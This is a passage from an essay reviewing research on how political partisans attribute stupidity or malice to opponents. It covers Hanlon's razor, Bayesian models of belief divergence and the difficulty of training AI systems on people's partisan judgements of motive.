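The difference probably comes mainly from the questions, because small changes in wording can reverse which fault people attribute to opponents more often. Hartman and colleagues cite a Pew poll in which 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, but only 36% called them more unintelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47% and 38%. Perhaps many people have a low opinion of the average American's intelligence, so opponents don't stand out. When an Axios poll let people choose from a list of adjectives, both parties picked "ignorant" for their opponents more often than "evil". To separate the three explanations, researchers could ask about one act, offer hatred, selfishness, ignorance and poor reasoning as possible causes, and vary whether a party's leaders or its voters were responsible.

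### Who approves of embezzlement?

Partisans also suspect some of their opponents of lacking ordinary morals, even if they prefer to call them stupid. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) asked about seven acts that almost everybody condemns: tax fraud, embezzlement, animal abuse, homicide, wrongful imprisonment, watching child pornography and cheating on a spouse. About 700 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, estimated what share of each party approved of these acts. On average, they thought 22.8% of their opponents approved, compared with 13.2% of their own side.

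Both figures are too high. In an earlier survey of 346 people, participants called only about 6% of the acts acceptable. People often overestimate small percentages, which could explain why they misjudged their own party. The partisan part of the error is therefore closer to the 10-point difference than to the full 22.8%. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* found a similar mixture of general and partisan error in beliefs about broader values. On average, liberals overestimated how much conservatives care about group loyalty, authority and purity by 0.55 standard deviations, conservatives by 0.34 and moderates by 0.28.

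Half the participants could earn 50 cents for accurate estimates. Their estimates for opponents were about 3 points lower than those of the other participants, a difference that could be due to chance. The prize in the experiment by Waytz and colleagues had a much larger effect. Some estimates may still have been insincere, as in other studies with small payments.

Puryear and colleagues then told some people that a particular opponent condemned these wrongs. They measured dehumanisation with statements such as that a person is "rational and logical" or lacks self-restraint, "like an animal". In a study of 810 people, the information reduced the average dehumanisation of an opponent from 3.75 to 2.60, about the same as for a political ally (2.66). Participants expected to solve puzzles with this partner, and the share who asked for somebody else fell from 16.7% to 9.8%. The information also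 made them expect the opponent to solve more puzzles, though condemning embezzlement has little to do with that skill. So people's judgements of an opponent's morality affect their judgements of the opponent's competence, and learning that the councillor disapproves of theft might make a critic think better of her economics.

The correction may work partly because any ordinary detail makes a stranger seem more human. In another study, dehumanisation averaged 4.13 when people had no extra information, 3.30 when they learned that an opponent shared everyday pleasures such as listening to music, and 2.99 when they learned that the opponent condemned the wrongs. Learning about shared pleasures, which involved no mention of morals, therefore reduced dehumanisation nearly three quarters as much as learning that the opponent condemned the wrongs.

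The last study, of 326 people, tested whether learning one opponent's views changed people's beliefs about her whole party. Learning that she condemned six wrongs cut the estimated share of opponents who approved of such things from 15.4% to 8.5%, but learning that she condemned only one left the estimate roughly unchanged, at 16.3%. Both versions reduced dehumanisation of the party, from 4.52 to 3.81 with six wrongs and 3.93 with one. A correction can evidently make people dehumanise their opponents less without changing the belief it is meant to correct. None of the studies tested how long the effects last.

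### What people assume about their opponents' reasons

If opponents have good reasons for a view, there is no need to explain it by stupidity or wickedness. Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to opposing reasons reduces negative impressions of ideological opponents*, found that people think their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons for their views. The more strongly participants believed this, the more they thought their opponents lacked both intellectual ability and moral character.

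*Partisan Animosity as Blame* reports an experiment on the effect of hearing an opponent's reasons. Participants read about standardised tests in primary schools, compulsory body cameras for police or animal testing, and said which side they were on. They then read arguments for the opposing view, arguments for their own view, or no arguments. An opponent of animal testing might learn that it had helped scientists discover life-saving treatments. People who read the opposing arguments thought better of their opponents' morality and intelligence. These three issues are less partisan than abortion or immigration, where people may already know the other side's arguments and reject them.

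Personal stories may earn more respect from political opponents than arguments do. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports that people respected opponents more when the opponents described their own experiences, especially of harm, because sharing these experiences made them seem more rational. One fictional opponent had lost her job because of regulations on coal. Listeners learn from her story what she wants to avoid, and her opinion then looks like a sensible response to it.

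People can also judge their opponents less harshly when those opponents don't know the facts. In *Political polarization*, 152 Americans chose an issue, wrote down three facts that supported their view, and rated people who disagreed on an 11-point scale where higher scores were harsher. They rated opponents who knew the three facts 7.9 and those who didn't 5.7. They rated opponents in general about 7.5, almost as harshly as if all of them knew the facts.

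But in a larger experiment in the same paper, participants rated a single opponent, who either knew their facts or didn't, and the difference disappeared (4.53 and 4.48). People may excuse ignorance only when a comparison draws their attention to it. In another experiment, 200 people rated an opponent who didn't know their facts. Those who also read an explanation of how differences in knowledge can cause disagreement liked her more (5.2 out of 10, compared with 4.4).

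### Expecting the worst motive

People may be inclined to suspect bad motives even when politics is not involved. Walmsley and O'Madagain tested this in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* with short stories about characters who have one good and one bad reason for a plan. In one story, a politician wants to hire an engineer both because he needs work and because she wants him to send messages that trick her opponent's supporters into voting on the wrong day. He refuses to send them, so she can either hire him for ordinary maintenance or hire a hacker to send the messages.

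In the first experiment, each participant read one of four such stories. They predicted what the character would do, rated both motives from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good), and said what they would prefer to do themselves. The worse they rated the bad motive relative to the good one, the more they expected the character to act on the bad motive. This held after the researchers controlled for how far from neutral each motive was rated.

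The second experiment used twelve stories and 967 people. The main finding did not hold overall, though it did in the four original stories. Walmsley and O'Madagain think this is because the bad motives in the eight new stories were milder, such as making a brother jealous. People tended to expect characters to act on the more extreme motive, good or bad. In the new stories, the bad motives were an average of 5.6 from neutral, compared with 7.4 for the good ones. In the original stories, the bad motives were more extreme, at 8.2 compared with 7.5. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They had also excluded 41% of the responses, mostly because people had failed attention checks or taken the test more than once.

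The evidence that people generally tend to expect the worst motive is therefore weak. The evidence that they tend to expect the most extreme motive is stronger, and this tendency resembles what Barasz and colleagues found when people explained votes for Trump.

"Fallacy" is also too strong a word. In another of the original stories, a man going into town wants both to buy his neighbour a present and to rob a pensioner. Many people buy presents for neighbours, but very few plan to rob pensioners, so the second plan reveals much more about him, and it may be reasonable to expect him to choose the robbery. Walmsley and O'Madagain anticipate the objection that a bad motive makes the whole character look bad, and reply that this is the bias they mean. But fictional characters have no real main motive, so nobody can show that the readers were wrong about it.

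In all twelve stories, participants expected the characters to behave worse than they said they would behave in the same position. They were evidently not just judging others as they judge themselves, which Armstrong says people tend to do, though some may have described their own preferences too favorably.

### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is the maxim "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity". Walmsley and O'Madagain present their work as evidence that people tend to do what the maxim warns against. But their stories offered a choice only between a good and a bad motive, not a mistake, so they don't show that people prefer malice to stupidity as an explanation. Hartman and colleagues' results suggest that partisans often already lean towards stupidity when explaining their opponents' views, and that this doesn't make them friendly towards those opponents.

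Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, state the maxim more carefully. Their version applies when a moral defect and an epistemic one (a fault in what somebody knows or how they reason) are both plausible explanations of an error, and it rules out the moral explanation if the epistemic one is adequate. They count selfishness, prejudice and lack of compassion as malice, and being misled or never having come across the evidence as stupidity.

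One argument for the razor is that it makes people's judgements more accurate by correcting their tendency to moralise too quickly. Ballantyne and Ditto accept that people in disputes probably have this tendency, but the razor improves accuracy only where error is the cause. They mention Pol Pot, whose regime committed genocide in Cambodia, as a case of malice. Other acts involve both malice and error, such as Richard Nixon's order to break into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated the whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg. People who always assume error will misjudge those who act from malice, who can take advantage of the assumption. If the councillor wants to keep poorer people out, she has a good reason to say that she never saw the research on rent caps.

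Whether the critic should give her the benefit of the doubt also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that trusting a malicious councillor would do three times as much damage as accusing an honest one. If p is the probability that she is honestly mistaken, the expected damage is 3 × (1 − p) from trusting her and p from accusing her, so trust is the better choice only if p is above 75%. If accusing an honest councillor would instead do three times as much damage as trusting a malicious one, he should trust her whenever p is above 25%. A critic who followed the razor would make the same choice in both cases, because it doesn't take the size of each harm into account.

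Another argument for the razor is that it makes people more charitable, even if not more accurate. "Stupid" usually sounds less harsh than "evil", but Ballantyne and Ditto point out that somebody who values intelligence above character, as a scientist might, could find "stupid" the worse insult. An observer may also blame people for their ignorance. During the pandemic, someone could accept that a neighbour who refused to wear a mask was misinformed, and still condemn him for not bothering to find out. In *Democrats and Republicans see each other as “more stupid than evil”* (Dolan, 2022), Hartman says that dismissing people as unintelligent, misinformed or brainwashed seems demeaning and dehumanising.

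A critic who calls the councillor stupid may mean that she lacks information, which gives him a reason to talk to her. If he means that she can't follow an argument, he has less reason to talk to her than if he thought her selfish, because he could at least offer a selfish person a deal. Several of Hartman and colleagues' descriptions of unintelligence, such as "irrational" and "don't appreciate facts", are closer to incapacity than to missing information. People who agree with these descriptions of their opponents may be no more willing to listen to them than people who call their opponents immoral.

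Using the razor also means assuming that the other person is wrong. If the critic has misread the research and the cap will not reduce the number of flats, both of his explanations of the councillor's vote are false, and choosing the kinder one may make him feel fair-minded without making him check. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest adding a rule that people should seriously examine their own competence and motives before attributing incompetence or bad motives to someone else. They also recommend asking opponents how they reached their view. The councillor, for example, might know of a study that the critic has never read.

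## An official denies election fraud: how careful reasoners can diverge over motive

Two people who reason flawlessly can disagree more about an official's motive after seeing the same evidence. Loyalty, suspicion and carelessness can also lead opponents to explain an act differently, but none of them is necessary for disagreement.

Suppose the official announces that there was no fraud in an election her party won. Two voters, Ada and Bill, agree that an honest official denies fraud 95% of the time if there was none and 5% of the time if there was some. They also agree that a partisan official denies it 95% of the time either way.

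Ada and Bill differ only in what they expected. Ada thought there was a 10% chance that the official was partisan and a 10% chance of fraud. Bill put these chances at 70% and 60%. Both thought that the official's motive had no bearing on whether fraud had occurred, so each can multiply the two probabilities to get a prior for every combination. They then multiply each prior by the chance of a denial:

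| | Ada's prior | Ada's prior × chance of denial | Bill's prior | Bill's prior × chance of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no fraud | 0.81 | 0.7695 | 0.12 | 0.1140 |
| Honest, fraud | 0.09 | 0.0045 | 0.18 | 0.0090 |
| Partisan, no fraud | 0.09 | 0.0855 | 0.28 | 0.2660 |
| Partisan, fraud | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.42 | 0.3990 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.8690 | 1.00 | 0.7880 |

For Ada, the probability that the official is partisan is now (0.0855 + 0.0095) / 0.869, or 11%, and the probability of fraud is (0.0045 + 0.0095) / 0.869, or 2%. For Bill, the same calculation gives 84% and 52%. They still differ by about 50 percentage points on fraud, but their difference on motive has grown from 60 points to about 73.

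Ada and Bill's disagreement about the official's motive grew because Bill thinks fraud is likely and therefore expected an honest official to admit it. He gave an honest official only a 41% chance of denying fraud, compared with 95% for a partisan one. Ada gave an honest official an 86% chance of denying it, so she learned little about the official's motive from the denial.

A disagreement about facts can create a disagreement about motive, even between people who started out agreeing about it. If Bill had shared Ada's 10% estimate that the official was partisan but kept his own 60% estimate that there was fraud, the denial would have doubled his suspicion of the official to 20%, while Ada's rose only to 11%.

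### What would bring them together

An audit could settle the question of fraud. Suppose Ada and Bill agree that an audit finds nothing wrong 95% of the time after a clean election and 5% of the time after a fraudulent one. If it finds nothing, Bill's estimate of the chance of fraud falls to 5%. But he still thinks there is a 71% chance that the official is partisan. Both kinds of official usually deny fraud after a clean election, so once he accepts that the election was clean, her denial gives him almost no evidence about which kind she is.

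To agree about her motive, they need to know what she did when an honest official and a partisan one would have acted differently. Suppose she admitted that fraud had helped her party in an earlier election before a court proved it. An honest official would do that 95% of the time and a partisan one 5% of the time.

| | Partisan: Ada | Partisan: Bill | Fraud: Ada | Fraud: Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
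| Before the denial | 10% | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| After the denial | 11% | 84% | 2% | 52% |
| After the audit | 10% | 71% | under 1% | 5% |
| After learning of her earlier admission | 1% | 12% | under 1% | 1% |

If the official had instead denied the earlier fraud, Ada would think it 68% likely that she was partisan, and Bill would think it 98% likely. Their estimates would still be much closer than before, but now both would suspect her of being partisan.

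All this depends on Bill trusting the auditors and the court. If he suspects them of being partisan too, he will discount their findings for the same reason he discounted the official's denial.

### A fuller model of the official

Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief*, modelled this kind of inference in more detail. In their model, observers assume that an authority deciding whether to debunk a claim cares about both accuracy and the effect on the people or viewpoint behind the claim. They then use inverse planning, working back from her decision to jointly infer her motives and whether the claim is true.

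The model has three unknowns. The first is t, the probability that the claim is true. The second is c, how much the authority cares about accuracy, from 0 to 1. The third is b, her bias, from −0.5 (against the viewpoint behind the claim) to 0.5 (in its favour). With the settings Radkani and colleagues chose, her net gain from debunking the claim works out as

gain = c × (1 − 2t) − b

and the probability that she debunks it is

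1 / (1 + e^(−10 × gain))

An unbiased authority who cares a lot about accuracy (c = 0.8, b = 0) will debunk a claim more than 99% of the time if it is 20% likely to be true, and less than 1% of the time if it is 80% likely to be true. An authority who cares little about accuracy and dislikes the viewpoint (c = 0.2, b = −0.3) will debunk it about 98% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second. This authority behaves much like the partisan official in the example.

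Radkani and colleagues simulated pairs of groups who disagreed about a topic, such as whether an election was stolen. One group thought claims from one side were on average 80% likely to be true, and the other thought 20%. Both groups began with the same beliefs about the authority, then watched her debunk five claims from that side. The researchers simulated 243 pairs, varying how certain the groups were about the topic, how accurate and biased they thought the authority was, and how certain they were about each.

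The groups came to agree about the topic in a minority of simulations. More often they stayed divided, and in some of these cases they also came to disagree about the authority. Agreement was more likely when people were unsure about the topic, when they believed the authority cared about accuracy, and when they thought she was impartial or favoured the side she was debunking.

The last condition also holds in the example with Ada and Bill. If the official had belonged to the losing party, a partisan official would have wanted to allege fraud and might have denied it only 5% of the time. Her denial would then have cut Bill's estimate of fraud from 60% to 19%. But such a denial persuades people only if they are fairly sure that she favours the side she is contradicting. In the simulations where they were unsure, those who believed the fraud claims concluded that she had opposed their side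 all along.

Distrust could also spread to a related topic. When Radkani and colleagues had the same authority debunk claims about which both groups were equally unsure, the groups usually moved apart, by about 8 percentage points in the median case and up to about 30. Silence can also affect beliefs. In one simulation, five debunkings brought the groups together, but one debunking and four silences brought them together on the opposite conclusion, closer to the claims the authority had debunked.

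Radkani and colleagues call their observers rational because of how they update their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. They acknowledge that they had not compared the model with real people's judgements.

### Punishment in an invented society

The group's later experiments, in *What people learn from punishment*, made that comparison for punishment instead of debunking. Participants read about imaginary societies in which an authority caught someone doing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and could punish them harshly, mildly or not at all. Participants judged how wrong the act was and how much justice, bias and selfishness motivated the authority.

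People who believed the authority cared about justice took punishment as a sign that the act was wrong, while those who believed the act was harmless took it as a sign that the authority was biased. The researchers fitted their model to the first study of 358 people, then used it to predict how beliefs would change in two further studies with 896 participants. The predictions correlated with the average changes at 0.87 for wrongness and 0.90 for bias, but only 0.65 for selfishness.

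In the last experiment, one group read that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless. Neither group knew anything about the authority's motives. Both then saw the authority harshly punish four people for daxing. Afterward, the groups still differed by 2 points on a seven-point scale of how wrong daxing was, and they now also differed by 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice. In another comparison, one group read that daxing was wrong and the other only that the authority was just. These two groups ended up almost agreeing on both questions.

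Nobody has party loyalties or cherished opinions at stake with daxing, so the participants' disagreement about the authority almost certainly came from what they had read. This is good evidence that ordinary people, not just simulated ones, can come to disagree about a motive without wanting to, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement between real partisans arises this way.

### Moving in opposite directions

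Ada and Bill both became more suspicious of the official, even though their views of her motive moved further apart. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this parallel updating. They reserve "polarization" for cases in which people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own belief. Many psychologists had treated polarization as a clear sign of irrationality.

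Jern and colleagues show that careful reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence when it depends on something besides the question at issue and they have different beliefs about that other thing. The official's denial is evidence of this kind because it depends on both her motive and whether there was fraud.

One change to the example is enough to polarize Ada and Bill. Suppose a partisan official denies fraud 95% of the time when there is fraud, but only half the time when there is none, because she sees no need to raise the subject. Ada and Bill still agree about how each kind of official behaves. But after a denial, Ada's probability that the official is partisan falls from 10% to 7%, while Bill's rises from 70% to 81%. Ada's probability of fraud falls from 10% to 2%, while Bill's rises from 60% to 62%.

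In Radkani and colleagues' simulations, debunking never made anyone believe the claim more, because the simulated observers did not suspect the authority of having something to hide. Real people sometimes do shift their beliefs away from what a distrusted source says. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source. They also rated a source as more reliable when it said what they already expected.

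Jern and colleagues applied their analysis to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deterred crime and another suggesting that it didn't. Both groups became more confident in their original view. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks most experts wrongly disagree and that this bias affects their studies. She can reasonably discount the unfavourable study, and with Jern and colleagues' numbers her confidence rises to about 88%. An opponent with the reverse beliefs becomes more confident that it doesn't deter crime. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that participants reasoned this way.

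They also found that such cases don't require carefully chosen numbers. When they filled in the probabilities at random, between 5% and 12% of trials produced divergence, depending on the set-up.

In their own experiment, 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient from two contradictory test results. For some participants, Bayes' rule implied that the results should strengthen their first diagnosis. More of these participants became more confident than in a control group, where about 20% did. But even when the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be right, only 43% became more confident. People's reasoning moved toward Bayes' rule, but many did not follow it.

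### How far careful reasoners can diverge

Bayes' rule still limits how two careful reasoners can diverge on a single question with a fixed set of ordered answers, such as how much fraud there was. If they agree how likely each answer makes the evidence, that evidence can't shift one's whole range of estimates down and the other's up. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that such opposite shifts can happen on several questions at once, and that the disagreement can last however much evidence of the same kind arrives.

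In Danenberg's example, one person thinks it 62.5% likely that the liberal policy is best on the economy, and the same on immigration. Another is equally confident in the conservative policy on each issue. Both then learn that either the two liberal policies are best or the two conservative ones are. Each person's confidence in their own side rises to 75% on both issues. Danenberg proves that, with two questions that each have two answers, only evidence of this kind, which links the questions without favouring either side, can permanently push people apart on both.

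The changed version of Ada and Bill's problem has this structure. An honest official after a clean election and a partisan official after a stolen one both deny fraud 95% of the time. Ada and Bill could never tell these two cases apart, however many independent statements they heard with the same percentages. If either case was true, they would eventually rule out the other two combinations of official and election. Ada would then think it about 1% likely that the official was partisan and the election stolen, and Bill would think it 78% likely.

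Even then, they wouldn't diverge about everything. Both would think it less likely that at least one of the two suspicions is true, with Bill's probability falling from 88% to 78% and Ada's from 19% to 1%. Danenberg proves that no piece of evidence can push careful reasoners apart on each question and also on every such combination. If partisans diverged in that way after seeing the same evidence, it would be hard to explain without faulty reasoning or a disagreement about what the evidence meant. Surveys usually cover each issue separately, so they rarely test this.

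Dorst identifies another limit in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. People who follow Bayes' rule can't expect their opinions to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved already. Before the announcement, Bill thought there was a 79% chance that the official would deny fraud, which would raise his suspicion of her to 84%, and a 21% chance that she wouldn't, which would lower it to 17%. The average, weighted by these chances, is the 70% he started with.

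Dorst argues that real people can often foresee how their opinions will change because they know which social and professional circles they are joining. A student who expects four years at a certain university to make her more suspicious of Republicans doesn't fit the standard model. Dorst takes this as a reason to look for other kinds of rational explanation, not as proof that people are irrational.

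Bill's calculation also suggests a test. Before the official speaks, researchers could ask people what they would conclude from a denial and from an admission. Someone who would become more suspicious either way is not learning about her motive from her answer.

### When the news contains no information

Differences in starting beliefs can explain so much that it is hard to show that anything else has an effect. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which starting beliefs should make no difference.

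About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They had to give a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

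Suppose a Republican guesses 60 murders per million people and reads that the answer is higher. If the answer really is higher, the message came from True News, and if it is lower, the message came from Fake News. She has just said that these are equally likely, so she can't infer anything about the source from the message. This is true whatever she thinks about crime or Obama, because the message only compares the answer with her own guess.

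Yet participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be from True News if it suited their party than if it didn't. The difference appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants had a reason to be careful, because accurate answers improved their chances of winning a $10 bonus. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

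Thaler attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, in which what people would like to believe distorts their conclusions. A careful reasoner would not show this distortion, even after starting with unusual beliefs. A wish to think well of their own side may also have distorted partisans' ratings of the parties' love and hate.

The design relies on people accurately reporting the midpoint of their beliefs. With two equally likely sources, a 9-point gap would also appear if people gave guesses while believing there was a 54.5% chance, instead of 50%, that the true answer was on the side that suited their party. A Republican might do this by giving a slightly lower murder rate than she believed, to seem moderate. Thaler considered misreported guesses and found them unlikely to explain the results, but a fairly small error of this kind would be enough.

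The effect is also modest, about what we would see if people treated a welcome message as 1.2 times as likely to come from an honest source as from a dishonest one. If Ada and Bill distorted their judgements of the official by that much, in opposite directions, their disagreement about her motive after the denial would be about 77 points instead of 73. Their different starting beliefs matter far more in this example. But a small distortion repeated with every piece of news could add up, and even balanced evidence would not cancel it out.

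### What shared reasoning guarantees

If people infer motives in the same way, as Armstrong proposes, then two people with the same starting beliefs and evidence should reach the same conclusion. They should also be able to understand each other when they disagree. If Ada knew what Bill had expected, she could work out that the denial would leave him 84% sure that the official was partisan. She would not need to assume that he was stupid or hated her party.

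Careful reasoning doesn't guarantee that the two people will agree about the official's motive, that sharing more evidence will help, or that either of them is right. Their shared assumptions about how honest officials and partisan ones behave could be wrong, and then evidence that brought them to agree might lead them both to the wrong motive.

The guarantee is also weaker for real people than for Ada and Bill. Many of Jern and colleagues' participants didn't draw the conclusion that their starting beliefs implied, and Thaler's participants seem to have favoured welcome news. Anyone who hears only that Bill thinks the official is partisan can't tell whether he reasoned carefully from suspicions he already held or believed what he wanted to. To find out, they would need to know what he believed before she spoke and what he would have concluded if she had admitted fraud.

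## A machine that learns values from people's readings of each other

Armstrong proposes assuming that one person's model of another is informative. If it is, a machine can learn what people want from their judgements of one another as well as from their behaviour.

He thinks programmers already do something like this without noticing. Suppose a programmer builds a clickbait detector by training a neural network on examples of clickbait and adjusting the settings until the results look right to her. An article counts as clickbait if people are likely to click on it although it isn't what they want to read. She can count clicks, but she can't observe what readers want, so she relies on her own sense of it when she picks the examples and when she approves the results. *Humans interpreting humans* makes a similar point about researchers who choose scenarios and adjust their formal models until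 the simulated agent seems human. Armstrong objects to neither practice, as long as people admit they are putting their own judgements into the system.

The method depends on the programmer and the readers agreeing about what readers want. Armstrong warns that people's readings of one another vary between individuals and cultures. He cites Joan Miller's 1984 finding that Americans typically explain behaviour by the actor's character, while Indians give more weight to circumstances. Programmers should therefore check whether people's judgements diverge widely in the area they are working in. For example, a story about a senator's expenses might be clickbait to her supporters and important news to her opponents.

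He also warns that these readings work only in typical situations, so a system trained on them will probably generalise badly. But he uses "typical" broadly. The failures he has in mind involve AIs or people who have redesigned their own minds, and he counts even seventh-century China as very typical compared with truly alien beings. By that standard, a quarrel between two political parties is typical too, so a defender of the method can't dismiss it as an exception.

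### One law, two answers

Suppose Republicans in a state legislature pass a law that requires people on food aid to work 20 hours a week. A machine that helps carry out the legislators' wishes has to identify what they want the law to achieve. If they want recipients to find jobs, it should suggest training courses and childcare, but if they want fewer people on aid, it could suggest longer application forms.

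The machine's developers ask 100 Republican and 100 Democratic voters why the legislators backed the law. Eighty-five Republicans say it was to help recipients into work, and 80 Democrats say it was to push poor people off the programme.

The developers could average the answers, which gives a 47.5% vote for the hostile motive. Averaging works well when errors are random, because they cancel out, but here the answers depend on party, so the average depends on whom the developers ask. The average would be 64% in a city with three Democrats for every Republican and 31% in a county with the opposite ratio, though the legislators and their motives are the same. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that, in practice, developers who train language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers almost always pool the judgements of many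 people.

Another option is to trust the legislators' own account, since only they have access to their deliberations. But legislators who wanted to push people off aid would be unlikely to admit it. If those who want to help say so 99% of the time, and those who don't make the same claim 95% of the time, hearing the claim raises the probability of a helpful motive from 50% to just 51%. Legislators would also have a new reason to lie once they knew a machine would act on what they said.

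Republican legislators' allies have a little less to hide than the legislators do, and people do sometimes attribute hatred to their own side, as many Israelis and Palestinians did. But Republican voters want to think well of Republican legislators and have mostly heard the legislators' own account of their motives.

People with no stake in the law have less reason to favour either side. But they may never have thought about it, and what they know about it probably comes from the two sides.

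Paying people for accurate guesses requires a correct answer to check the guesses against. The prize that led American partisans to judge their opponents more kindly rewarded them for matching what those opponents said about themselves. A machine trained on such answers would learn to predict what legislators say about their own motives, which its developers could find out by asking the legislators directly.

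### Correcting for each side's slant

The most promising option is to model how each group of observers tends to err and correct for it. Suppose the developers know that half of all such laws have a hostile motive. They also know that Democrats call the motive hostile in 90% of the hostile cases and 60% of the benign ones, while Republicans do so in 30% and 5%. If each party gives one verdict on a law, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, Bayes' rule gives these results:

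| Democrats' verdict | Republicans' verdict | Probability that the motive was hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 90% |
| Hostile | Benign | 53% |
| Benign | Hostile | 60% |
| Benign | Benign | 16% |

Democrats are right about only 65% of the laws and Republicans about 62.5%, but both are informative because each calls the motive hostile more often when it is. The information comes mostly from answers that go against a party's slant. If Republicans call a Republican law hostile, that alone raises the probability of a hostile motive from 50% to 86%, while the same verdict from Democrats raises it only to 60%. In this sense, Armstrong's assumption can hold despite a large partisan bias. This helps little with the food aid law, however, because both parties gave the expected answers, and the probability barely moves from 50%.

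The correction also depends on knowing the error rates. To measure them, the developers need a set of laws whose true motives they already know. Without one, they have only the pattern of answers. With the rates above, both parties would call the motive hostile for 15% of laws, only Democrats for 60%, only Republicans for 2.5%, and neither for 22.5%. At least three accounts fit those figures exactly:

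| Account | Share of laws with a hostile motive | Probability of hostility when only Democrats see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties are slanted, as above | 50% | 53% |
| Democrats are always right | 75% | 100% |
| Republicans are always right | 17.5% | 0% |

If Democrats are always right about motives, Republicans notice a hostile one only 20% of the time. The same data also fit Republicans always being right and Democrats seeing hostility in 73% of benign laws. Each party could therefore find its own view of the other confirmed. More answers of the same kind wouldn't show which of the three accounts is correct, since all three predict them equally well.

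This is the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong described, moved from the actor to the observers. They write the probability of a person's behaviour, π, given what the person wants, R, as a sum over possible planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum cannot be calculated without a probability for each planner. Likewise, calculating the probability of an observer's answer, given the legislators' motive, requires a probability for each slant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related doubt about Shah and colleagues' proposal to have machines learn people's biases alongside their preferences. They argue that unless something limits which errors people might make, nothing ensures that the machine learns the right ones.

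A third group of observers would narrow the possibilities if its errors were unrelated to those of the other two groups. But people who follow the same news tend to make the same mistakes. Even three independent groups would leave one ambiguity, because swapping "hostile" and "benign" in both the motives and the error rates changes none of the predicted answers. To rule out the swapped version, the developers have to assume that people judge each other's motives at least somewhat better than chance. That assumption is reasonable and close to Armstrong's own, but it doesn't show which party is more slanted.

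Developers could look for known motives in leaked letters and confessions, but these come mostly from scandals, so error rates measured on them may not apply to an ordinary vote. Experiments are another source, since researchers can assign people an intention, as Barrett and colleagues did, or offer them a choice that seems to reveal one, as Halevy and colleagues did. But inferring a motive from such a choice requires assuming that the player understood the game and chose competently, which is an assumption about the planner.

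Even good calibration would work only while the bias stayed the same, but partisans' readings of each other's motives vary with the stakes and how threatened they feel. Developers who measured error rates in a quiet year, using low-stakes laws, would probably correct too little during an election campaign.

### The politics of the people who label

Developers already collect human judgements that depend partly on the speaker's intent, especially labels for hate speech. The same sentence can be an attack, a joke or a quotation, and a slur can be an insult from one speaker and a friendly greeting from another.

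*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a dataset of some 50,000 comments. About four annotators reviewed each comment and answered ten graded questions about it, and the resulting scale adjusts for how severe each annotator is. Because this adjustment only compares annotators with one another, it can show that one is harsher than another, but it can't detect when they all misread a certain kind of speaker.

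*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that annotators' political identity and gender were associated with significantly different labels for images from the United States and text from the Netherlands. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025) reports experiments in the same two countries in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge could interfere with their judgement of a text's stance. If people's politics affects how they read a speaker's position, it seems likely to affect how they read the speaker's motives too.

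Annotators' ideology can have a modest effect on the labels they choose, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) studied labels for social media posts about American elections. Ideology mattered most for the label "speculation", with a strength of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and less for "hate speech", at 0.17. Annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to call a post hate speech. This could reflect the choice of posts as much as any general readiness to see hatred.

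Many projects can't measure how annotators' politics affect their labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six annotators to judge whether TikTok comments were anti-immigrant, and it lists as a limitation that the researchers did not select them by political orientation. These studies also concern labels for content. None asked annotators of different parties why the author wrote the post, so the effect of politics on that judgement is still unmeasured.

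### Language models as observers

Developers might use a language model as the neutral outsider, since it belongs to no party and doesn't tire of questions. The first studies of how models read motives give some reason for caution. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared models with people who had rated four possible motives for a disclosure: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and rivalry or revenge. The models gave malice less weight than people did, and virtue more. The study used people's ratings as the standard, so the models' kinder answers may be no less accurate. But a machine that learned from those answers would have a bias opposite to the one partisans show towards their opponents.

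*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) argues that a model can reach the same moral verdicts as people while attributing different motives. Sensible verdicts are therefore poor evidence of how a model reads motives. Models also differ, rather as Miller's Americans and Indians did. In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), one model tended to explain people's successes and failures by luck and task difficulty, while two others favoured effort and ability.

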